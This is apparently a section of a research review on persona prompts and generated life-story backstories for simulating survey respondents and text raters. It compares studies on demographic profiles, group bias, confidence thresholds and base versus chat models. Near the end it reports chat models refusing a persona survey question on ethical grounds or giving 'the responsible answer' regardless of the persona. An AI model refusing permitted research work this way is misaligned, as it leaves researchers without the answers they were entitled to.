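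Orlikowski and colleagues found the result for new raters surprising, but Hu and Collier's figures make it less so. Three of the five datasets appear in both papers, and in those three, demographics and any recorded attitudes predict only 2.5 to 5.1 per cent of the disagreement about the same text. Even a model that had learned these average differences perfectly would reduce its typical error by less than 3 per cent. The training data also included few raters, 182 for intimacy and 86 for safety. The experiment is good evidence that four demographic facts are of little use for predicting a new rater's ratings, but much weaker evidence that groups rate alike.

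Rater ID numbers helped predict ratings, which they wouldn't have done if the variance that Hu and Collier could not explain were all carelessness and chance. At least some of that variance must come from stable personal habits that the recorded facts don't capture.

Giving the model raters' ID numbers also improved the spread of its predicted ratings. On texts that divided the raters, the Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual ratings was smallest when the input included these IDs. A simulation can therefore reproduce disagreement by learning each rater's habits, but it needs past ratings from every rater.

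### Choosing which facts to include

If demographics predict so little, researchers can put other facts in the profile, but a large survey may offer hundreds. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared six ways of choosing five of them. They tried to predict the answers to 20 questions in each of four surveys: the general social surveys of the United States and Germany, and the World Values Survey in both countries. Six instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered once for every respondent.

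| Method | Which five facts go into the profile |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Those that correlate most strongly with the answer to the target question |
| Feature importance | Those that a random forest, a standard prediction method built from many decision trees, relies on most |
| Semantic similarity | Answers to the questions closest in meaning to the target question |
| Response variation | Answers to the questions that divide respondents most, the same five for every target question |
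| Set selection | Those that a language model picks from the full list |
| Scoring | Those that a language model rates highest when it judges each one separately |

Selecting persona facts by correlation or feature importance gave the best results. Language models selected worse facts, though they did better when picking from a list than when scoring each fact separately. Their selections were also inconsistent across repeated runs. The smallest models picked their most frequent choice for a question only about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 57 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B.

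This fits Hu and Collier's survey test, where the most useful facts were also those that predict people's answers. But both of the best-performing methods need human answers to the target question, and a researcher who has those already knows how the public answered. The methods are therefore useful only when an earlier survey asked the same question or a similar one.

Fröhling and colleagues also suspected that the value of a persona depends on how much people disagree, which they call human response variation. For questions with unordered options, they measure it by entropy divided by its maximum. A yes-or-no question scores 1 if the public splits evenly and 0.47 if it splits 90 to 10. For ordered scales they use a measure called dissention:

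dissention = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(1 − |i − mean| / width)

Here pᵢ is the share of people choosing point i, and the width is the highest point minus the lowest. On a five-point scale, the dissention is 1 if half the public chooses 1 and half chooses 5, but 0.42 if half chooses 2 and half chooses 4. Entropy is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how far apart the answers are.

The researchers chose target questions from among the most and least divisive. In the US General Social Survey, one of the least divisive was about how much time people had spent on active military service. One of the most divisive was whether discrimination is the main reason for differences in jobs, income and housing between Black and white Americans, on which the public split almost evenly. Simulated answers were closer to the human distribution on the most divisive questions when the model was given personas,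 and on the least divisive questions when it wasn't, with exceptions mainly in the German General Social Survey.

A likely reason is that a model without a profile gives much the same answer every time, which works well only when nearly everybody agrees. On those questions, adding a profile can also make the model miss a majority answer it would otherwise have got right.

However, a question can split the public in half even if no recorded fact about people predicts which side they take. Fröhling and colleagues also scored only the pooled answers of the whole sample, so swapping the simulated answers between respondents would leave the score unchanged. Their results therefore can't show whether the right respondents gave each answer.

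Some of the benefit may come from variety alone, since different profiles can produce different answers even if the facts in them are irrelevant. A test with randomly chosen facts would help settle this, but the study didn't include one. The nearest equivalent is the response-variation method, in which facts are chosen without regard to the target question, and it also did better than using no persona.

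## Whether persona prompts bring model answers closer to human raters and respondents

To test whether a persona prompt helps, researchers ask a model the same question with and without the prompt and compare both sets of answers with those of real people. Early comparisons showed small average gains that varied from model to model. Studies from 2026 also report results by group, and for some groups the model's answers match real people's less closely with a persona prompt than without one.

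### Early comparisons

Hu and Collier ran this test on two datasets of toxicity ratings, one of politeness ratings and one of judgments of whether a reply is ironic. They sampled 600 ratings from each dataset and had models predict each one with and without the rater's persona variables. The table shows the average error in points on the rating scales, first as the mean change across six large models and then for two of the six.

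| What people judged | Mean change with profile | GPT-4, without → with | Llama-2-70b, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of tweets | −0.14 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 1.70 → 0.91 |
| Toxicity of online comments | −0.22 | 0.87 → 0.90 | 1.51 → 1.01 |
| Politeness of emails | −0.05 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 1.42 → 1.10 |

The profile made GPT-4, the best model overall, slightly worse on all three scales. It improved only on irony, where its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.52 to 0.58. The mean rise across the six models was 0.02.

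Llama-2-70b, the only base model of the six, gained the most. On the tweets, its answers explained 40 per cent of the variance in ratings with the persona prompt, up from 17 per cent without it. However, the regression on the same ratings attributed only 3 per cent of the variance to the persona variables, so most of this gain can't have come from the information about the rater. The profile may have helped a base model predict what kind of text should come next. Without Llama-2-70b, the mean change on the tweets would be −0.01 instead of −0.14.

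The results for the online comments were similar. The average error fell by 0.22 points, but the variance explained did not rise. A constant error doesn't affect the variance explained, so the profiles must have moved the models' ratings as a whole towards the human level without making the models better at predicting which ratings would be high and which low.

Hu and Collier also grouped texts by how raters disagreed. On some texts, raters disagreed often but only slightly. Ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, for example, have high entropy because they are spread over several points, but a low standard deviation because those points are close together. Across four open models, profiles reduced error most on these texts. For toxicity, the reduction was significantly larger than for every other pattern of disagreement. For politeness, it was also the largest, but not all the differences were significant.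 Hu and Collier attribute this to profiles being able to shift a model's rating by a point but rarely from 0 to 4, which would be needed to match some raters of a deeply divisive text.

Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, looked at groups instead of individual raters. A later version of the preprint covers nine models, including newer ones such as Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers compared the models' ratings of offensiveness in Reddit comments and politeness in emails with the average ratings by men, by women, and by Asian, Black and White people. They then named a group in the question, for example asking how offensive a White person would find the text.

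Naming a demographic group in the prompt did not consistently bring model ratings closer to that group's ratings. On offensiveness, GPT-3.5 came closer to Asian and Black raters, but GPT-4 came no closer to Black raters. On politeness, both models moved further away from Black raters. Some models, particularly GPT-3.5 and Tulu2, refused fairly often to rate offensiveness when the prompt named certain groups, such as Black people. These refusals may have affected the results.

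### Whose judgments a model gives without a profile

A profile has to counteract any existing skew in the model's answers. Without a profile, all nine models in Sun and colleagues' study were closer to White raters than to Asian or Black raters on both tasks. Most were also closer to women than to men on politeness, and within the GPT and Tulu2 families this leaning was stronger in the larger models.

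In these comparisons, each text has fewer Black and Asian raters than White ones, and an average of two ratings varies more by chance than an average of six. A model's answers could therefore seem further from the smaller groups' average ratings even if the model favoured no group.

Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this using 43,402 ratings that 971 people gave to 7,210 texts. They grouped the raters by gender, race (Asian, Black or White), education (three levels) and age (eight bands). They tested 23 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. Eleven were available in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The researchers scored how closely each model's probabilities for the five points of the scale matched a group's ratings, with 1 being a perfect match.

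The average similarity was 0.089 higher for White than for Black raters in the base models and 0.047 higher in the instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, a difference of 0.047 is the same as moving 19 per cent of the probability by one point. When the researchers matched the groups for the number of raters per text, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models and most of the base models. The default leaning is therefore real, though probably smaller than the raw gaps.

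Every model leaned towards college-educated raters, whereas gender made almost no difference, with gaps below 0.01 on average. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

### Which groups a profile helps

Occhipinti and colleagues then added profiles that stated one or two facts, such as "woman" or "Black woman", and measured how much the similarity between the models' answers and that group's answers changed. Similarity rose for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it rose for five, fell for five and stayed about the same for two.

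Larger instruction-tuned models matched human ratings better overall, but model size was almost uncorrelated with how much a profile helped (a correlation of 0.016 across all 23 models). Larger models may be better at judging the text but no better at judging how groups differ.

On average, persona prompts made base models' answers more similar to those of every group than prompts with no persona did. For instruction-tuned models, they increased average similarity to White people, men, and people with a college degree or at most a high-school education. They reduced it for Asian people, women, people with a graduate degree and, most of all, Black people, whose similarity score fell by 0.033.

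The profile lowered similarity mostly on offensiveness ratings, where it fell by 0.074 for Black raters, about 0.035 each for Asian raters and women, and 0.087 for Black women. On intimacy, similarity fell reliably only for Black raters, by 0.018, and on politeness it fell for none of these groups.

To help explain the pattern, the next table shows how far each group's average rating was from the average of all raters, and how far the group's profile moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so 0.25 is one point on the original five-point scale.

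| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: shift from profile | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: shift from profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly like everyone else, but a profile describing a woman raised the models' ratings. For Black raters, the profile shifted the models' ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile elicits a stereotype of the group rather than the group's actual judgments.

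Overshooting alone can't explain why the match with Black raters got worse. If a model started at the average of all raters and moved up by 0.080, it would end up 0.028 from the Black average, closer than the 0.052 it started from. More likely, the models already rated many comments as too offensive, so raising those ratings moved them further from the human ones. Consistent with this, the more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the more similarity the model lost, with a correlation of −0.93.

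The same mechanism made profiles look helpful on politeness. Without a profile, the models' average rating was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for the human raters. Profiles tended to raise the ratings, which corrected part of this error, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved them in the direction the group actually differed. The base models' gains have a similar explanation, at least for offensiveness. These models had rated it too high, and most profiles lowered their ratings. The base models also started further from the human ratings than the instruction-tuned models did, so they had more room to improve.

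Any error common to two groups' profiles would cancel out when the groups are compared, but subtracting rows of the table gives mixed results. On offensiveness, Black raters scored 0.070 above White raters, and the profiles put them 0.106 above. On politeness, Black raters scored 0.029 above White raters, but the profiles put them 0.048 below. The profiles were nearly right about the politeness gap between Asian and White raters, giving −0.022 instead of −0.026. Without human ratings, a researcher could not have known which of these comparisons to trust.

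The Reddit comment described earlier, on which four women disagreed much more than four men, shows how a profile can affect the spread of answers. The table gives the shares of the human raters and the probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B.

| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model, no profile | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
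| Model, "man" profile | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Model, "woman" profile | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The "man" profile raised the similarity to the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91, but the "woman" profile raised the similarity to the women's ratings only from 0.64 to 0.67, because it replaced one wrong answer with another. With the "woman" profile, the model assigned 84 per cent of its probability to "not offensive", while one of the four women had chosen "very offensive".

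Each text has only about six ratings, so the averages over thousands of texts are much more reliable than any single comparison. All three tasks are in English, and the ratings come from a single collection.

### What an average near zero can hide

If a profile brings a model 0.02 closer to each of three groups and takes it 0.06 further from a fourth, the average effect is zero. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the profile was useless but harmless, which would be seriously wrong for the fourth group.

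Weighting the groups by size makes such losses even harder to see. If Black people made up 12 per cent of the raters, their loss of 0.074 on offensiveness would lower the overall score by 0.009, and a gain of about 0.010 for everyone else would cancel it. Occhipinti and colleagues avoided this by giving each group equal weight, but the average for the instruction-tuned models was still near zero.

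This matters most when a persona-prompted model is supposed to stand in for a particular group. Suppose a website wants to know which comments its Black users would find offensive. On these results, an instruction-tuned model with a Black profile would typically predict this less accurately than the same model without one. But the model without a profile gives answers closer to those of White raters, so it isn't a good substitute either. To find out whether the profile helps, the website needs at least some ratings by Black users on the same kind of text, because a good score for all groups together, or for the same group on another task, is not enough.

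### Adding more facts to the profile

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) compared single demographic labels with fuller descriptions by testing every combination of the demographic facts recorded in five datasets. The datasets cover toxicity, sentiment, politeness, offensiveness and the emotions people reported in situations they described. The sentiment data records nine facts, which gives 511 combinations. They used five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

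The researchers measured agreement with individual human ratings by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. They used accuracy for emotions, which have no natural order.

| Task | Models that some profile improved | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4 of 5 | Mistral-7B rose from 0.276 to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation |
| Sentiment | 3 of 5 | Llama-3.2-3B did best with gender alone |
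| Politeness | 1 of 5 | Race lowered Llama-3.2-3B from 0.349 to 0.252 |
| Offensiveness | 2 of 5 | Race raised Qwen2.5-7B from 0.205 to 0.256; age lowered Gemma3-12B from 0.248 to 0.152 |
| Emotion | 3 of 5 | Age raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points |

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks with one to three informative facts and falls when the prompt contains all the facts. The full set was never the best choice, but their results include exceptions to the one-to-three range, such as a combination of five facts that worked best for DeepSeek-R1-7B on sentiment. In 12 of the 25 model-task pairs, the best number of facts was zero.

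Chance favours small sets in this design. Eight facts, as in the toxicity data, can form 56 different sets of three but only one full set. The best of 56 scores will usually beat a single score even if all the prompts are equally good. The researchers also used the same ratings to choose the winners and to measure their gains, so the gains in the table are probably somewhat inflated. But chance doesn't fully explain the results, because the full set made most models worse on toxicity by a statistically significant amount. More demographic facts don't reliably help, but the evidence for an ideal number is weak.

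Choosing the right facts in advance is also difficult. Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared how strongly each fact predicts the human ratings with how well models did when given that fact alone. The 25 correlations between the two ranged from −0.60 to +0.57, and none was significant. In surveys, by contrast, the facts that best predict people's answers also tend to be the most useful in a profile. The difference may be due to the low R² of rating tasks, where no fact predicts the ratings very well. Each correlation also covered only five to nine facts, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

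Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that adding a demographic fact helps when its subgroups react to the same words in similar ways, which they call directional coherence. On sentiment, men and women gave opposite weight to many words, and the researchers argue that no single persona prompt could satisfy both. But each prompt names only one gender, so a gender label should be able to convey a strong difference between men and women. The offensiveness results don't fit the explanation well either. Coherence was higher for age (0.139) than for race (0.058), yet adding race helped some models, while adding age often made results worse.

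### Survey answers with and without a persona

Most of these studies concern ratings of text. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, made the same comparison for opinions, using 31 questions from the World Values Survey and the records of 2,596 US respondents. Two small chat models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, answered every question once with up to eight facts about the respondent (gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity) and once with the same prompt without them.

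With the persona, Llama-2-13B's share of exactly correct answers fell from 37.0 to 36.6 per cent, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 39.1 to 39.8 per cent. Random guessing would get 27.3 per cent right. On a second measure that gives credit for near misses, Llama-2-13B scored slightly lower with the persona and Qwen3-4B scored the same. None of these overall differences was statistically significant.

Giving the models eight facts about each person improved on the prompt without a persona by less than one percentage point at best, even though that prompt ignored who the person was. It was the same for every respondent, and the researchers used a low temperature, so each model mostly repeated one answer per question.

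The paper's results are too weak to support its abstract's claim that personas significantly worsen the answers in many cases. Only a handful of the many subgroup comparisons were significant, and one of those was an improvement for a group of four farm owners. The largest changes tended to occur in very small groups like this one, where a few answers can move the score a lot.

Taday Morocho and colleagues' results show no sign of the losses for minority groups that Occhipinti and colleagues found. For Black respondents, exact matches rose from 33.7 to 33.9 per cent with Llama-2-13B and from 35.2 to 36.8 per cent with Qwen3-4B. For people with low incomes, they rose by between one and two points in both models. These small changes may be noise, and the two studies measured different things. Taday Morocho and colleagues counted correct answers for individuals, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues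 compared a group's spread of ratings. Still, it would be wrong to assume that a profile always harms the same groups.

Both of these models are small, and Llama-2-13B is old. Newer models respond more strongly to a profile, which can exaggerate differences between groups. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models received each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, while simulated people within each party differed too little from one another. As a result, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in answers as it does among real people.

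OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme, with a party gap 2.23 times too large and a spread within parties only 41 per cent of the human spread. It answered all of a persona's questions in one go, which may have made its answers more consistent, so the comparison with the other models isn't entirely fair. But the model infers far more from a profile with party and ideology than the profile justifies, so the profile clearly doesn't fail here because the model ignores it.

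### Setting aside uncertain judgments

A model that relies too much on a thin profile might do better if it could indicate when the profile contains too little information. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tried this in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* They call the problem persona sparsity and give the example of guessing a person's favourite drink from the fact that they are a doctor. Their models had to choose which of two answers a particular person had given or preferred, then rate their certainty from 1 to 100.

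Before any filtering, GPT-4 was right 72.5 per cent of the time on average across four datasets, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It scored 94.6 per cent on one of them, a set of Reddit profiles, largely because one of the two answers openly matched the profile. It averaged 65 per cent on the other three.

The researchers then singled out judgments with a certainty of at least 80. On the Pew questions in OpinionQA, GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of these cases and 60 per cent of the others. On preferences between chatbot replies, the figures were about 90 and 70 per cent. This threshold kept only 16 per cent of the Pew answers, 12 per cent of the chatbot preferences, and 4 of 506 judgments about people's reactions to distressing news articles.

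The method also depended heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on the Pew questions when it stated high certainty. Cohere's Command R+ reached the threshold on only 2 of about 3,000 Pew questions.

Dong and colleagues removed facts from the profile to check whether certainty reflects the amount of information in it. On the Pew questions, the number of judgments that GPT-4 made with high certainty fell from 480 with the full profile to 239 with three facts and 10 with religion alone, as it should. On the chatbot preferences, the number fell only from 120 to 92, and GPT-4 was still right in 88 per cent of those 92 cases. Often one reply was better whoever was judging, so high certainty can mean that the question is easy for anyone rather than that the profile is informative.

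People were about as accurate as GPT-4 at this task. When three crowdworkers judged each of 300 Pew answers from the same profiles, their majority vote was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 62.3 per cent for GPT-4. The paper reports that GPT-4 outperformed people when certainty was high, but GPT-4 was right on 38 of 48 answers and people on 30 of 42, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

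Later evidence on this remedy is indirect and not very encouraging. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered multiple-choice questions about court rulings, some of which had no correct option. It still chose an option in 60 per cent of those cases, with an average stated confidence of 91 per cent. Ignoring answers below 90 per cent confidence removed many of the errors, but finding a suitable threshold required questions with known answers. To set a threshold for simulated respondents, a researcher would similarly need some real answers from the people being simulated.

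Two other studies compared model judges with real users but did not ask the judges how certain they were. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the best judge's ratings of personalised answers correlated with the users' ratings at only about 0.37, and all the judges rated the answers too highly. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) gave four judges much more than demographics, including academic papers linked to the user. The judges predicted whether users would be satisfied with parts of a research report no better than always guessing the more common answer.

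Even a well-chosen threshold would help only with predictions about individuals. A researcher estimating how a whole group would answer can't discard the 84 per cent of Pew answers that GPT-4 was uncertain about, because people whose answers are hard to guess from their profiles are also part of the group.

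## How life-story backstories are generated

With only a short profile, a model must infer almost everything about the speaker. A backstory adds details such as where they grew up, what happened to them and what they care about. Few collections of real people's life stories are large enough for a survey, so researchers usually generate backstories with language models.

### What a story adds to a list of facts

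In an example that Moon and colleagues published, the speaker describes being "in my 60s" and coming from "the backwoods of this country". The family sometimes went hungry, and breakfast could be Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk, yet the mother spent the child's allowance on roses at 29 cents a stem. The backstory gives the speaker's age and shows a poor, rural childhood. It also hints at things that few questionnaires cover, such as the speaker's contentment with a simple life and not daring, as a child, to protest about the roses.

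The story is vague on other points. The speaker might count as homeless "by some standards" but could also spend thousands of dollars more a month, so their income is unclear. The published part doesn't reveal the speaker's race, gender, education or party.

Moon and colleagues expect the details in a life story to narrow down who the speaker is more than a few demographic facts do. They cite research on how age, gender and personality show in the language of blogs and social media posts. Language models are trained on such texts, so they may have learned which opinions go with which ways of describing a life. Wang and colleagues raised the problem that group labels often appear in text written by people outside the group, which a first-person story may also avoid.

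*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same Berkeley group, relies more heavily on the work of the psychologist Dan McAdams. According to his theory of narrative identity, people make sense of who they are through an evolving story that connects their past, present and expected future. The theory is a reason to try life stories, but it is not evidence about language models, because it concerns how people understand lives they have actually lived.

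An invented life story contains no information about any real respondent, so it can't improve a prediction of that person's vote the way knowing their party can. But stories can make simulated people with the same demographics differ from one another, which matters for the spread of a group's answers.

The formula for silicon sampling shows how this works if a story S takes the place of the background:

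P(answer) = Σ P(answer | S) × P(S), summed over all stories.

Generating a random life story S samples from P(S), and answering a question after that story samples from P(answer | S). If the model were ideal and the stories didn't depend on the question, averaging the answers over all stories would give the same distribution as asking without a story. Stories can therefore improve the pooled answers to a single question only by correcting a mismatch with the population or a flaw in the model. Researchers can select stories so that their mix fits the population, or a story may lead an imperfect model to use knowledge it would otherwise not use.

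Errors can also arise in two terms of the formula. A model may write too narrow a range of stories, or it may give much the same answer after every story.

### Anthology

Moon and colleagues call their method Anthology. They considered published autobiographies and oral histories but found too few of them. Interviews with real people seemed promising, but they are expensive, and sharing them raises privacy problems. The researchers instead generated about 10,000 stories as follows:

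1. They chose davinci-002, the largest base model available to them at the time.
2. They gave it a prompt consisting of the word "Question", the request "Tell me about yourself" and the word "Answer".
3. The model continued the text at a temperature of 1.0, so it picked each next word according to its own unaltered probabilities.
4. People inspected the results and removed unusable text.

The prompt is written like the start of an interview transcript, so a base model is likely to continue it with somebody's answer. Both papers quote a short version of the prompt. The full version also includes questions about the speaker's age, where they grew up, which events shaped them, and what they value and enjoy. Moon and colleagues kept the wording simple because complex or academic language produced more highly educated speakers.

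The first few words of a backstory strongly influence the rest. Once the model has written that the speaker is 23 and was born in the Dominican Republic, everything after that has to fit those facts. A lower temperature would make unusual openings, and therefore unusual speakers, rarer.

Moon and colleagues call the results natural stories because the researchers decide nothing about the speaker in advance. The 23-year-old lives in Queens, plays the guitar and dislikes people who talk in cinemas. Another speaker, who grew up on welfare, recalls a stepmother and then reflects at length on why God allows suffering. That story never gives the speaker's current age, although the prompt asks for it. Researchers therefore have to estimate missing demographics before they can match the stories to a population.

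The paper argues that writing a story and answering questions as its narrator require the same ability, since both mean continuing a partial text about one person. This is plausible, but a model could write a convincing account of a childhood and still be wrong about how people with that childhood tend to vote.

### Stories written from a demographic profile

Researchers can avoid missing demographic facts by putting them in the prompt. For what they call demographics-primed stories, Moon and colleagues took a real survey respondent's age, income, education, race and gender, plus political affiliation for the survey wave on politics. They put these facts before the request "Tell me about yourself. Please describe in detail." and shuffled their order each time.

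Base models sometimes ignored the profile and wrote about someone else, so the researchers used an instruction-tuned version of Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B at a temperature of 1.1. In the published example, the profile describes a white man aged 65 or older with a postgraduate degree and a household income between $10,000 and $20,000. The story begins by restating these facts as if filling in a form. It then describes a retired university teacher with three children and several grandchildren who enjoys hiking, cycling and photography and feels grateful for his blessings.

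Nothing in the story explains how a retired academic came to live on so little or what that is like. The income appears in the opening lines but doesn't affect the rest, whereas poverty is present throughout the natural story about the roses. Two examples prove little, but they illustrate the risk that a tuned model writes a pleasant, standard life around whatever facts it is given.

Natural and demographics-primed stories also differ in the model, prompt and temperature used to generate them. If one kind works better in a survey, the comparison can't show whether the starting profile or the tuned model made the difference.

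More recent studies also have models write descriptions from profiles. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues drew the sex, age, education and income of simulated participants from US census data. They then prompted a model to add a name, personality traits, hobbies, social surroundings and life experiences, without mentioning attitudes to security or privacy. One description begins by telling the model that it is Marcus, a 34-year-old warehouse supervisor who coaches his daughter's soccer team.

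Li and colleagues generated the descriptions at a temperature of 1.0 so that they would vary, and the answers at 0.3 so that they would be stable. Because the lower setting makes each simulated person's answers more predictable, differences between simulated people have to come almost entirely from their descriptions.

In two other versions, the model also wrote about the person's attitudes. One described how the person generally handles security and privacy, and the other covered the test's specific subject. For example, Marcus might quickly accept an app's permission requests whenever the app seems useful. This method is partly circular, because the model invents an attitude and then answers questions about it. If the invented attitudes are wrong for the population, the answers will probably be wrong too.

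### Interviews instead of a single question

Anthology's single prompt did not reliably produce long stories, so Kang and colleagues put base models through a simulated interview, a method also known as Alterity. They shortened ten questions from the American Voices Project, a Stanford University oral-history project. The first asks for the speaker's life story from childhood onwards. Others are about a crossroads in the speaker's life, important friends, the neighbourhood and recent changes in daily routine.

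The model answers interview questions one at a time, and each prompt includes all the earlier questions and answers, so the prompt for the tenth question contains the previous nine exchanges. The base models Mistral-Small (24 billion parameters), Llama-2 (70 billion) and Llama-3.1 (70 billion) generated about 40,000 life stories this way, at a temperature of 1.0.

The last five interview questions ask about political views, race, staying healthy, vaccination and mental health, so a backstory may contain opinions on the subject of a later survey. In one published backstory, the speaker calls himself a moderate Democrat who supports same-sex marriage and prefers lower taxes. If such a story works better than a demographic profile, the narrative form may explain only part of the improvement. A fairer comparison would include a short list of the same opinions.

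| Kind of story | Model that writes it | What the model receives | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (Anthology) | Base model davinci-002 | An open question | About 10,000 |
| Demographics-primed (Anthology) | Instruction-tuned Mixtral-8x22B | A real respondent's demographics and an open question | One per respondent |
| Description from a profile (Li and colleagues) | A model that follows written instructions | Census-based demographics and a request for personal details | One per simulated participant |
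| Interview (Kang and colleagues) | Three base models | Ten questions in turn, with all earlier answers | About 40,000 |

Kang and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the length of the interviews. In describing the method, they say the average is 2,500 tokens (words or word fragments) and many stories reach 5,000, but in explaining their choice of models, they say the stories often exceed 20,000.

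The smaller figures are much more likely to be right, and the larger one may be a slip. In a separate test, ten questions produced an average of 2,107 words, or roughly 2,800 tokens. The two complete base-model interviews in the paper are each under 2,500 words. A story of 20,000 tokens would have about 15,000 words, and Llama-2 can handle only about 4,000 tokens at once.

In the same test, the answers got shorter as the interview went on. The first question alone produced 598 words, the second added 289, and each of the last five added about 125. Much of the length therefore comes from the life story itself.

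### How a second model checks the answers

Base models tend to contradict themselves or drift off topic in long texts. A speaker born and raised in California may later claim to have always lived in another state. The text may also stop being an interview. In one rejected answer, the model credited a Freesound user for the sound of a hurdy-gurdy, and in others it produced web code.

Checking 40,000 interviews by hand would take too long, so Kang and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model such as GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 as a critic. After each answer, they prompted the critic with yes-or-no questions about possible faults. If it found one, the base model generated a new answer to the same interview question.

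Checking each answer separately greatly reduces the number that must be generated. If 10 per cent of answers are faulty, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of ten-answer interviews will be free of faults. Throwing out every faulty interview would require about 29 answers for each usable interview, while replacing only the faulty answers would require about 11. Separate checks also keep a faulty answer from influencing the ones that follow.

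The critic is supposed to reject only clear factual contradictions and obviously stray text, and the researchers don't restrict the opinions that speakers express. A stricter critic might remove unusual speakers along with the errors, bringing back the narrow range of voices that the base model was meant to avoid.

However, none of the six critic prompts that Kang and colleagues published covers contradictions between answers. They cover comments by other people, code, editor's notes, new questions, irrelevant answers, and text in the third person or about something non-human. The irrelevance prompt explicitly allows rambling answers that relate to the question.

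The published interviews contain errors that these prompts would not catch. The moderate Democrat says "as mentioned earlier" that he lives in New Jersey, but he hasn't mentioned it. He was born in India and later refers to "white men like myself", which is possible but odd. A Republican speaker is very excited about the possibility of getting COVID-19. Real people also ramble and contradict themselves, but these errors look more like a model failing to keep its text coherent.

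Some stray text also seems to have remained in the stories. The most common ten-part sequence Kang and colleagues found was a row of equals signs, which occurred 1,072 times. A single long row can be counted many times, so the number of affected stories may be lower. Still, what the paper calls consistency may come more from removing stray text than from removing contradictions.

### Why the researchers prefer base models

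The argument for using base models is that their training text was written by millions of people, so they can generate life stories for characters as different as a devout Christian, a lonely man from Tennessee and a library manager from Texas. Assistant training, by contrast, teaches a model to use one helpful, polite and largely unemotional voice, which Kang and colleagues describe as often liberal, professional and cautious.

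The way backstories are generated can affect both terms of the formula above. When Kang and colleagues had chat models write backstories, they repeatedly got young professionals in or near the technology industry, whatever demographics they asked for. Their published example is Alex Rivera, the child of two Seattle teachers. Rivera took radios apart as a child, studied computer engineering, moved from a start-up to a larger company in San Francisco, and now runs half-marathons and plays guitar in an indie band.

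Chat models also had trouble answering as the people in the stories. A survey of political hostility needs those answers even when they are objectionable. DeepSeek-R1 refused a question about reducing the number of voting stations in areas that support Democrats, on the grounds that the premise was unethical. Another chat model answered "never" as "the responsible answer", regardless of the speaker's views.

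Moon and colleagues overstate their case when they call tuned models completely unsuitable for writing backstories because the answers are short, evasive and vague. They used a tuned model for their own demographics-primed stories. The retired teacher's story is neither short nor evasive, and Alex Rivera's is long and fluent. The complaint that the stories are too similar is more convincing, but Kang and colleagues support it with an impression and one example rather than a count.

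Base models have clichés of their own. The phrase "I was born and raised in a small town in" occurs 285 times in the interview stories, and speakers often remark that mental health is just as important as physical health. If the count covers all 40,000 stories, the small-town phrase appears in fewer than 1 per cent of them, so this repetition doesn't make the stories uniform. To trace these phrases, Kang and colleagues searched a sample of about 3 million documents from C4, a large collection of web text, and seldom found them in similar contexts. This is weak evidence that the models don't simply copy common passages, because the sample covers only a small part of their training data.

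Base models are also harder to control, as the primed stories show. A researcher who needs a life story for one particular profile may have to accept a story in a tuned model's voice or generate many natural stories until one fits.

The main practical problem is access to base models, since developers of many leading commercial models offer only the tuned version. Moon and colleagues point out that a developer need only keep the base version that came before it, but outside researchers can't use that version unless the developer releases it. Researchers can download base versions of some open models, such as the eleven that Occhipinti and colleagues tested, though these are generally smaller than the best commercial systems.

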